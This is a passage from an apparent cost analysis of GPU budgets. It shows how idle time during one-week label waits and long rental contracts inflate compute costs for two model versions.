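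Finally, a budget based on hours of use can omit the time GPUs sit idle. Suppose version A keeps its eight GPUs reserved during a one-week wait for labels at each refresh. Over the eight refreshes, the idle time costs $43,000, about twelve times as much as the training. For version B's 64 GPUs, the same waits would cost $344,000, adding three quarters to the compute bill. A long contract can increase the total even if its hourly rate is lower, because it also covers idle time. One-year H100 contracts cost $2.10 to $2.70 an hour in April 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. At $2.10, a year of 64 GPUs costs about $1.2 million, more than twice the cost of renting them at $4 an hour only for the time version B uses them.
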